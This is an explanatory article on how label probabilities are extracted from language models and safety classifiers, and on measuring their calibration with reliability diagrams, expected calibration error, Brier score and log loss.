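# Confidence and calibration of labels assigned by language models, and what low confidence says about the task definition

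## What a label probability is and what it can mean

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. Social scientists use it to separate factual news sentences from opinionated ones, find hate speech in online comments, or group reports of protests by type. Large language models now do much of this work, at a scale that would be too expensive with human coders alone. For each text, a model can return a single answer, such as "subjective", or a probability for every possible answer, such as 70% subjective and 30% objective. These probabilities seem to measure how far to trust each answer, and researchers can use them to decide which labels to keep, which texts to pass to a person, and where the categories may need work. Whether the probabilities are suitable for these uses depends on what the 70% is a probability of.

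### From next-token probabilities to labels

Given any stretch of text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first produces a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then converts the scores *u* into probabilities that add up to one:

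$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The result is 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

A language model can classify text using only its next-token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The more probable word decides the label. "Positive" and "negative" are the label words, the words the model must produce to name a label. Other tokens also receive some of the probability, so the label words' probabilities rarely add up to one, and a common remedy is to divide each by their sum. If a model gives 0.56 to "subjective" and 0.24 to "objective", the missing 0.20 lies on other tokens, and dividing by 0.80 yields 0.7 and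 0.3. A model can also write its probabilities as numbers in its answer, but these may differ from the ones calculated from its next-token probabilities.

The pair 0.7 and 0.3 is a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible label. The hard label keeps only the most probable one, "subjective", so a sentence at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, examined whether this discards useful information. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities on 3,575 sentences, each of which five people had labelled as factual, as the writer's opinion or as mixed. The probabilities carried information about human judgement for two of the three labels. Among sentences with the hard label "factual" or "writer's opinion", a higher probability for that label generally went with a larger share of the five people choosing it. No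 comparable trend appeared for "mixed".

Some researchers also use "soft label" to mean the annotator distribution, the share of human annotators who choose each label for an item. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), for example, uses *soft-label training* to mean training a model on those shares. A model's soft label may resemble the annotator distribution, but the resemblance has to be measured.

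Two numbers summarise a soft label. Confidence is the probability of the chosen label, 0.7 in the example. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over all the labels:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. With two labels, it peaks at 1 bit for an even split, and a split of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.88 bits. Entropy adds nothing to confidence when there are only two labels, since one falls whenever the other rises. With three labels it can add information. For example, the soft labels (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. The first suggests a problem with the boundary between the two labels that share the probability, which can't be seen from confidence alone.

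### Three meanings of "0.7 subjective"

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers have used label probabilities for two quite different purposes. Some take 0.7 as the chance that the model's answer is correct. Others take it as a forecast that 70% of annotators would choose the label. The usual explanations, such as "an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time", do little to separate the two, because the "event" could be the model getting the answer right or a person picking that label.

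A third possible meaning is the degree to which the text fits the concept. Fuzzy logic, a family of logics for vague statements such as "Petr is young", uses degrees of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry describes truth values that run from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) treated subjectivity as a matter of degree by having annotators rate 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective).

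A degree differs from a probability, though both lie between 0 and 1. *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* (Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, 2021) gives the formal reason. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of two statements determine the degree of their conjunction, whereas the probability of sun at noon and rain at midnight depends on how the two events are related as well as on the probability of each. Degrees and probabilities also differ in practice, because more information can push the probability of being correct towards 0 or 1, but a person who knows everything about a half-subjective text will still rate it as half subjective.

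Suppose that 100 annotators label the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library, which is a shame," given only the names of the two labels. Sixty choose "subjective" because of the last clause, and 40 choose "objective" because most of the sentence reports a vote. The researcher uses the majority's choice as the reference label for scoring predictions, so a model that answers "subjective" is correct. A well-informed model could be 95% sure of that answer, since a lean of 60 to 40 among 100 people leaves little doubt about which label will get the majority. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks "subjective", however, is 0.6. If asked how subjective the sentence is, the same annotators might settle on about 30 out of 100. These invented figures of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 can all be accurate at once because they measure different things.

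Each of the three claims requires its own test. To check a chance of being correct, one has to collect many labels with about the same confidence and count how many match their reference labels. A forecast of how annotators will answer can be checked on a single item if enough people label it. *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Nakov, 2023) discusses an item for which 100 annotators judged whether "Look, there's a legend here" implies "See, there is a well known hero here". Fifty-seven said that it does, 42 said that the question stays open, and one said that the sentences contradict each other. A model that put all its probability on the first answer would match the majority but fail to predict the other 43 answers.

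Evidence about degree has to come from ratings or comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements about pairs of texts, such as which of two campaign advertisements attacks the opponent more. The researchers used a statistical model to turn those judgements into a position for every text on one scale, and compared the language models' scores with these positions. The language models answered on a scale from 1 to 9, which keeps degree separate from confidence. For example, a model can put 95% of its probability on the score 2, and so be very confident that an advertisement is only slightly negative.

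People can each be sure of their answer and still disagree, so their certainty is a weak guide to agreement. Gailit and colleagues asked annotators how certain they were of each rating, expecting lower certainty on the texts that divided them. The correlation was −0.09 and not statistically significant.

It is also doubtful that a language model's token probabilities carry any of these meanings by default. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates written text will reproduce how often people write "heads" in such a context, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. A model meant to give the best single prediction should answer "heads" every time, with probability 1. Only a model meant to report the odds should give 0.7. Pretraining on raw text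 rewards imitation, while later reinforcement learning rewards individual good answers and so favours concentrating probability on one of them, although developers usually add a penalty that limits this shift. Wagner and Abend conclude that users should ask the model to state probabilities explicitly. Their argument shows that a token probability need not equal the chance of being correct, but not how close the two are on a given task. The same doubt applies to probabilities that a model writes out. Wang and Li, who collected theirs in that form, did not assume that they matched human judgements.

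### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Among predictions made with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

In this formula, *ŷ* is the label the model chose and *y* is the reference label. If a model assigns 100 labels with a confidence of 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. If only 75 are, the model is overconfident at that level. Few predictions share the same confidence, so researchers group those with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy to get the expected calibration error.

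The formula describes a collection of predictions, and Baan and colleagues caution that the trust it inspires may not extend to individual predictions. Calibrated probabilities are also not necessarily useful. A model that is right on 70% of all texts and assigns 0.7 to every label is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which labels are wrong.

Calibration depends on which labels count as correct, and that depends on the task definition, which is everything the annotator has to go on about what the labels mean, from a bare label name to a codebook with rules, exclusions and examples. Suppose a model labels 100 news sentences "subjective", each with a confidence of 0.7. In 50 of them the writer expresses an opinion, in 20 the only opinion is inside a quotation, and 30 contain no opinion. If quoted opinions count as subjective, 70 labels are correct and the model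 is calibrated at this confidence level. If only the writer's own opinions count, 50 labels are correct and the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though its probabilities are the same.

Quotations caused this kind of trouble in the Estonian study. Gailit and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate all 1,000 texts, with a prompt that defined a subjective text as one expressing its author's thoughts and opinions but gave no rule for quotations. GPT-5 rated many news stories with quotations as highly subjective, while people rated them as objective. The gap between the average human and GPT-5 scores reached 70.3 points out of 100 on one story. One could call this a model error, since the prompt did mention the author, or equally say that the people filled a gap in the instructions with an unwritten convention.

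Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that standard validation assumes one correct rating per item, but an ambiguous item or criterion can leave several ratings correct. Annotators who have to choose between "yes" and "no" will pick one, and the record won't show whether any of them found both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call such a rating task underspecified. Adding a "maybe" option, with the instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, fixes the answer format but doesn't make the criterion clearer. Where the disagreement is inherent in the task, even a large majority is a questionable standard of correctness. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to the usual practice of scoring confidence against the majority label in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

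### Where low confidence comes from

A soft label of 0.55 against 0.45 looks the same whatever produced it, and at least five things can.

Confidence may be low because the text itself is ambiguous, as with "legend", which can mean a famous person, an old story or the key to a map. Context may also be missing. Gailit and colleagues excluded texts of under 100 characters because these were often a single sentence or a headline and tended to hold too little information to judge. The model may lack the ability or the knowledge. The older model in Wang and colleagues' study underrated the similarity of two prescriptions because it had not learned that both drugs relieve pain. The probability may be split between label words with similar meanings, so that "opinionated" receives some of the probability that should go to "subjective", an effect called surface-form competition. Finally, the definition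 may not determine which label applies. One of the Estonian annotators wondered whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" is an objective or a subjective statement.

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data and irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty, which better modelling can reduce. Uncertainty caused by an unclear task definition fits neither category well. If nobody has decided whether a statement about human rights counts as subjective, a stronger model cannot remove this uncertainty, but the person who wrote the definition can remove it by adding a sentence.

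## Getting label probabilities out of a generative model

Some of these causes leave evidence in a model's output that is missing from the final soft label. For example, the next-token probabilities show when "opinionated" takes probability away from "subjective", but dividing by the sum of the two label words' probabilities removes this evidence. The extraction method therefore affects both the numbers and what a researcher can later learn from them. The main options are to read the next-token probabilities, score whole labels, sample several answers and count them, or ask the model to state a number.

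### Reading next-token probabilities

Suppose a prompt asks for one word, and the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to "subjective", 0.18 to "objective" and a total of 0.40 to all other tokens. Renormalising, or dividing the label words' probabilities by their sum of 0.60, gives 0.70 and 0.30. This takes one pass through the model per text and no text generation. It requires access to the probabilities, which are available to anyone running an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public).

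Renormalising assumes that the missing 0.40 would divide between the labels in the same ratio as the rest. The tokens that hold it can show whether this is reasonable. If 0.25 of it lies on "opinion", the model has put part of its probability for "subjective" on a synonym, and counting that part raises "subjective" from 0.70 to 0.67/0.85 = 0.79. If most of it lies on "I", the model may be about to refuse with "I can't help with that", and 0.70 then describes a choice it would seldom make. Probability on "mixed" or "neither" suggests that the two labels don't cover the text. A single token is weak evidence, since "I" could also begin "I think it is subjective", so it helps to generate full answers for a sample of the texts where the leftover probability is large.

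Some of the leftover probability may belong to other spellings of the label. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models whether given adjectives described an online comment, and added up the probabilities of every token that spells "yes". Llama 2 had six such tokens, which differed in capitalization and leading spaces. The list for Llama 3.1 had thirteen, including versions with punctuation and the German "ja". They left out positive answers that begin differently, assuming that the probability of those answers rises and falls with the probability they counted. They also did not divide by the total for "yes" and "no", so a score of 0.6 could mean that "no" had 0.4 or almost nothing.

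Label probabilities of 0.0042 and 0.0018 also renormalise to 0.70 and 0.30, so the combined share of the label words is worth storing next to the soft label. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) changed two lines of vLLM, a program for running open models, so that it excludes all non-label tokens before computing the probabilities it returns. This avoids a slowdown when users request many probabilities, but it hides the combined share, because the label probabilities then add up to one for every text. Anyone who uses this shortcut should first measure the combined share on a sample without it.

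Asking a separate question about each label preserves more information but requires one call per label. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (Pauk and Pacheco, 2025) uses true/false questions and divides each label's probability of "true" by the sum over all labels. If "true" gets 0.8 for "subjective" and 0.4 for "objective", the soft label is 0.67 and 0.33. Values of 0.08 and 0.04 give the same soft label, but the raw values show that the model gave "true" a low probability for both labels.

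### Labels of several tokens

Reading only the next token works if every label begins with a different token. Dhar and colleagues give the example of four labels for messages to a bank: card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. The first three begin with the token "card", so the first token cannot distinguish them.

One solution is to score each label as a whole. The probability of a label *y* for a text *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

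$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Converting these sums back to probabilities and dividing each probability by their total gives the soft label. The model has to score every label for every text, although it can reuse its computation for the part of the prompt that stays the same.

Long labels are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) describes a common remedy, adjusting for length so that short options gain less. If this means averaging the log-probability per token, it can overcorrect. For example, suppose a one-token label has probability 0.30 and the tokens of a three-token label have probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The product for the longer label is 0.28, slightly below 0.30, but its per-token (geometric) average is 0.65, more than twice as high. This average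 is not the probability of the label, and it favours labels whose last tokens are highly predictable from the first. Single-token codes such as A and B avoid the problem, although models may give one letter more probability regardless of the text.

Dhar and colleagues instead arrange the labels in a *label token trie*, a tree in which labels with the same opening tokens share a branch. At each fork, the program renormalises the model's probabilities over the tokens that continue a valid label. In the bank example, it first compares "card" with "cash", which might get 0.8 and 0.2. It then adds "card" to the prompt and compares "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in", which might get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying along the branches gives 0.40 for card_arrived, 0.24 for card_declined, 0.16 for card_in_transit and 0.20 for cash_transferred. The probabilities sum to one, however many labels there are.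 The token "_transit" needs no extra pass, since nothing else can follow "card_in". The computation needed grows with the number of forks, and on a task with 60 labels Dhar and colleagues halved the number of repetitions to reduce it.

The trie can disagree with whole-label scores because it renormalises at every fork. Suppose "card" has a raw probability of 0.6 and "cash" 0.2. After "card", most of the probability goes to "_lost", which is not on the list, and only 0.1 goes to valid continuations. After "cash", 0.9 goes to "_transferred". The whole-label scores are then 0.06 for the three card labels together and 0.18 for cash_transferred, which becomes 0.75 after renormalising. The trie gives cash_transferred only 0.25, because it renormalises at the first fork without accounting for the probability later lost to the missing label. A large gap between the two methods is another sign that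 the label set may be missing a label.

Either way, the label probabilities are a reconstruction. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that the model may never write the continuations being scored. They trained a medical model to write answers to questions about images, then scored every possible answer by its summed log-probability. The gap between the resulting confidence and the accuracy averaged 0.26 for classification and 0.42 for counting cells. The highest-scoring count was wrong in all 126 cases, even though the counts the model wrote were on average closer to the truth than those from the specialised system Tang and Chen built to replace it.

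### When the interface hides the alternatives

Commercial interfaces often return log-probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 1 or 0 for each of five moral themes in a text, such as care and fairness, and received the 20 most probable tokens for each answer. If "1" had a log-probability of −0.36 and "0" had −1.20, for example, they converted these to probabilities of 0.697 and 0.301, then scaled them to sum to 1, which gave "1" a probability of 0.70. If the opposite label was missing from the 20 tokens, they gave the chosen label a probability of 1.0.

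A label missing from the list of returned tokens can have a probability as high as that of the last token listed. With 20 tokens, treating it as zero usually causes only a small error. If the chosen label has 0.90 and the twentieth token has 0.0005, the true confidence is at least 0.9994. With five tokens, the chosen label might have 0.30 and the fifth token 0.08, so the true confidence could be as low as 0.30/0.38 = 0.79. Recording this lower limit is safer than recording 1.0.

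The rule is also easy to misapply. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model answers "0" for fairness and "1" is missing from the list. Their formula should give a probability of 0 that fairness is present, but the example gives 1.0, which is the confidence in the answer "0". DeepSeek-V3's official interface returned −9999 for every candidate token, so every text got a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini wherever they needed probabilities.

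Some interfaces return a probability only for the token that the model produced. In the running example, this would be 0.42 for "subjective". If the model always produces its most probable token, the probability of "objective" could be anything from 0 to 0.42, so the renormalised confidence could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

Token probabilities are harder to get from recent models. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers (*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, 2026). None returned usable token probabilities. Some of the 19, such as the Llama and Qwen models, have open weights, so researchers can still get the probabilities by running these models on their own machines.

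Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities depends on the settings. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the produced token when reasoning was turned off. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the later models, although one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels received an empty list after switching on structured outputs, a setting that forces answers into a fixed format. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 still lists a setting without reasoning, but the directory LLM Reference lists no such setting for GPT-6 Astra.

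Support for log-probabilities can also differ between two interfaces to the same company's models. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface does not provide them, yet Dhar and colleagues obtained them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The only reliable check is a trial request with the exact settings of the planned run, which should confirm that the alternatives are present and that their probabilities add up to no more than one.

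### Sampling answers and counting

Sampling can estimate label probabilities from the text of the answers alone. The researcher sends the same prompt *n* times and divides the number of times each label appears by *n*. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, should be 1 for these shares to estimate the model's own probabilities. Lower values inflate the share of the most probable answer, and at 0 the model gives the same answer almost every time.

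In the running example, 20 answers might include 8 answers of "subjective", 4 of "objective" and 8 of something else. The researcher can now read those last 8 and see whether they are synonyms, refusals or complaints about the choice. Labels of several tokens also need no special treatment. But only 12 answers are usable, and they give estimated label probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 0.70 and 0.30.

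The random error of a share *p* is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a label's probability is estimated from its share of sampled answers, a share of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10 with 20 usable answers and 0.05 with 100. Sampling can also miss rare labels entirely. A label with a probability of 0.05 will be absent from 20 answers 36% of the time, so a unanimous result doesn't mean that the model's confidence is 1. Because compute grows in proportion to the number of answers, researchers may want to sample a few answers for every text and add more where the first ones disagree.

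### Asking the model to state a number

A stated number takes less computation because the model can give it in the same answer as the label. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line to each prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. In a check covering 48 combinations of model and task, the line changed accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points. However, DeepSeek V3.2 gave no estimate for 55% of the texts.

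Pauk and Pacheco used a separate prompt to show the model a text with one possible label and ask how likely that label was to be correct. They repeated the prompt several times and averaged the answers. With more than two labels, the probability of the chosen label doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided among the others, so the model has to estimate a probability for every label. These estimates may then need renormalising because they may not add up to 100.

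The reliability of a stated confidence depends heavily on the model. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the median calibration error over 15 tasks was 0.07 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also tend to use only a few round values, so many texts get the same confidence.

Ibrahim and Zaki mainly wanted to test decision models, a new type of model that takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, cost $0.027 per 1,000 texts, compared with $0.04 to $7.90 for the language models. It was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks. On a task about empathy in conversations, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the texts, and only 38% of those labels were correct. Jev assigns all of its probability to the listed options, so there is none left over that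 could indicate a missing label.

### Reasoning before the label

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. If the trace ends with "so the sentence expresses an opinion", the label "subjective" is almost certain to follow. The label's token probability then measures how well the label fits that trace, and is little evidence of whether another trace would have led to a different label.

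*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in models that answer questions about images. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do both again with the earlier text still in its context. The probability of the first answer was informative, but after one more round it rose to almost 1. On one set of questions, reasoning traces that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to produce higher final confidence, even when the answer was wrong. Reasoning that converges on the answer is enough to cause the effect, even if it never states the answer word for word.

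To find the probability of a label given only the text, one has to average over the traces that the model might write:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{traces}} P(\text{trace} \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}, \text{trace})$$

In practice, this means running the model several times, with a new reasoning trace each time. Suppose 7 of 10 traces end in "subjective" and 3 in "objective", each with a label probability of 0.99. Each run looks nearly certain on its own, but the average probability of "subjective" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. Counting the final labels gives the same result here and doesn't require access to probabilities. Resampling only the label from one fixed trace would miss nearly all of the variation.

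The probabilities of the tokens inside the trace are a doubtful substitute. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 traces from a small reasoning model for each of 500 maths problems and examined a popular score based on the least confident stretch of each trace. The score mostly reflected trace length, and once Mallappa accounted for length, it carried no information about whether the answer was correct. Labelling tasks may behave differently, but the result is a reason to check any such score against length first.

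Earlier labels can influence later ones in the same way. Chen and colleagues' prompt asks for five labels in one answer, so the probability of the fifth depends on the four already written. This matters for the safety classifiers that write a list of labels.

### Scores from safety classifiers

Google's ShieldGemma is a safety classifier, a model trained to detect harmful text. It takes a text and a written policy as input, and "Yes" means that the text violates the policy. The score is the softmax probability of "Yes" over the tokens "Yes" and "No" alone, so logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No" give 0.82. This is the same calculation as renormalising over two label words, and it also discards the probability of all other tokens.

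Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used ShieldGemma to study slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. They assumed that the slur was the main reason for a text's score, so they treated a score above 0.5 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. But the score is for violating the policy, so a text with a reclaimed slur could also score highly because of other hateful content. Other classifiers provide less information. WildGuard returns yes/no flags without a harm category, and Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe", adding codes for the types of harm, such as S1 and S3, after "unsafe".

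Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared three ways to recover a score for each category from such output. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6. After "unsafe", it writes S1 first with probability 0.9 and S3 first with probability 0.1, and if it starts with S3, it adds S1 with probability 0.5. The conditional probability of S1 is 0.9, but this ignores the 0.4 chance that the text is safe. The joint probability multiplies all the steps, giving 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The marginal probability adds up every output that contains S1, including those where it comes second, giving 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.57.

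The full sum covers far too many possible outputs to compute. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore followed only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 0.99, and dropped very unlikely sequences. They measured how often a text that belongs to a category scores higher than one that doesn't. For Llama Guard 3 on about 2,300 synthetic texts, this was 0.91 with the marginal probability and 0.78 with either of the others. On BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, the figures were 0.81 and 0.64. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show whether a score of 0.57 means a 57% chance. The method needs many passes through the model for each text, which may make it too slow for live moderation.

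### Choosing a method

Direct comparisons of the methods are rare. Pauk and Pacheco tested five by having a model identify the moral theme of tweets by members of the US Congress. They scored the labels with F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels. True/false questions scored 0.50, multiple-choice questions 0.46, stated confidence 0.42 and sampling 0.39. The fifth method, which measures how probable the text is given a description of the label, scored 0.41. These scores measure only the accuracy of the labels, and a method that picks better labels may still give worse probabilities. Access to the model and the form of the labels usually limit which methods can be used before accuracy is compared.

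| Situation | Method | Cost per text | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities, one-token labels, no reasoning | Add up spellings and renormalise | One pass | Share of probability outside the labels |
| Full probabilities, labels of several tokens | Whole-label scores or a trie | One score per label, or one pass per fork | Label length; continuations missing from the label set |
| Labels may overlap or fail to fit | True/false question for each label | One call per label | Raw values before renormalising |
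| Interface lists only the top few tokens | Renormalise, using the last listed token as the limit for a missing label | One call | False certainty when a label is missing |
| No token probabilities | Sample answers and count | Many calls | Random error; rare labels |
| No token probabilities, small budget | Ask for a number for every label | One call | Large differences between models |
| Model reasons before it answers | Sample new traces and average or count | Many long calls | Near-certainty within each trace |
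| Classifier answers yes or no | Renormalise over "Yes" and "No" | One pass | Wording of the policy |
| Classifier writes a list of categories | Marginal probability of each category | Many passes | Categories scored only when written |

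## Measuring whether the probabilities are calibrated

None of these methods guarantees that labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. To check, a researcher needs reference labels for a sample of the texts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only the model's confidence for each text and whether its label was correct. But they found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so users have to measure calibration themselves.

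### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model labels 100 sentences as subjective or objective, and its confidence takes only three values. Comparing the labels with the reference labels gives these results:

| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

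A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each group. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the two more confident groups lie below the diagonal and the third lies on it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the labels and adds the results:

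$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b| = 0.50 \times 0.11 + 0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0 = 0.07$$

Confidence thus differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. Subtracting overall accuracy from mean confidence gives 0.81 − 0.74 = +0.07, which indicates overconfidence. This difference matches the ECE only because no group is underconfident. If a model is overconfident on some labels and underconfident on others, the signed difference can be close to zero while ECE is large.

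### Bins, sample size and rare labels

When confidence takes many values, the groups are ranges called bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. Overconfidence and underconfidence can then cancel within a bin. Suppose 45 of 50 labels are correct at a confidence of 0.71, and 30 of 50 are correct at 0.79. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 0.75 raises ECE to 0.19.

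Equal-width bins can also leave most of the labels in one or two bins. Putting the same number of labels in each bin avoids this, but it can change the ranking of models. With 15 equal-width bins, Ibrahim and Zaki found a median ECE of 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.157 for the decision model Jev. With equally filled bins, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, although Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead of Jev under every binning tested.

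Small samples push ECE upwards because chance deviations in either direction count as gaps. If a model is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.8, a bin of 10 labels will still show an average gap of about 0.10. The average falls to 0.03 with 100 labels and 0.01 with 1,000. Finer bins reduce cancellation, but they add noise because each contains fewer labels. Repeating the calculation on random subsets shows how much a result depends on the sample. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) did this with 200 random splits of its texts into halves. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.043 to 0.053 for Jev and from 0.037 to 0.046 for a competitor, OpenAI Decisions. Because these ranges overlap, a small difference on a single split is weak evidence that one model is better calibrated.

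Rare labels have little influence on ECE because it averages over all the labeled items. Suppose a model screens 1,000 comments for hate speech. It labels 950 of them "not hateful" with a confidence of 0.98, and 98% of those labels are correct. It labels the other 50 "hateful" with a confidence of 0.85, but only 25 of those are correct. ECE is only 0.0175, even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 35 percentage points on the label the researcher cares about.

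Computing ECE separately for each label exposes this problem if the sample contains enough cases of the rare label. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) uses a similar approach for tasks where a text can have several labels, and adapts the bins to the data. On large datasets with many rare labels, language models were worse calibrated than classifiers trained for the task.

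### The Brier score and log loss

A model can also lower its ECE by providing less information. If the model in the first example had given every label a confidence of 0.74, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would have fallen from 0.07 to 0.

The Brier score doesn't have this loophole. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one:

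$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, a correct label adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over all 100 labels is 0.1865. Giving every label a confidence of 0.74 would raise the score to 0.1924, because it discards the differences in confidence between labels.

The difference between these two scores has two parts. Dividing the labels into groups with different accuracy lowers the score from 0.1924 by 0.0127, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy raise it by 0.0068. Changing the three confidence values to 0.84, 0.70 and 0.55 would remove that increase and lower the score to 0.1797. Any further improvement would require higher accuracy or a better separation of right and wrong labels. A Brier score therefore doesn't measure calibration alone, and one model can score better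 than another because it makes fewer mistakes.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest, and so best, when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. In general, stating *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the lowest possible expected score. The mean absolute difference lacks this property. In the same example, its expected value is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but 0.30 for stating 1, so exaggerating improves the score.

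Log loss, another proper scoring rule, uses the probability that the model gave to the reference label:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(\text{reference label})$$

Stating 0.7 for the label with a 70% chance gives an expected log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for stating 0.5 and 0.76 for stating 0.9. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes near-certain errors. If the probability of the reference label drops from 0.01 to 0.001, log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, whereas the squared error of a wrong label rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

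Log loss is infinite when the correct label has a probability of zero, so one wrong label with a stated confidence of 100% makes the average useless. Rounding can also create zeros. Jev and OpenAI Decisions round to two decimals, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* replaced each zero with 0.005, half the rounding unit, before taking logarithms. The Brier score is usually easier to use for stated or rounded probabilities.

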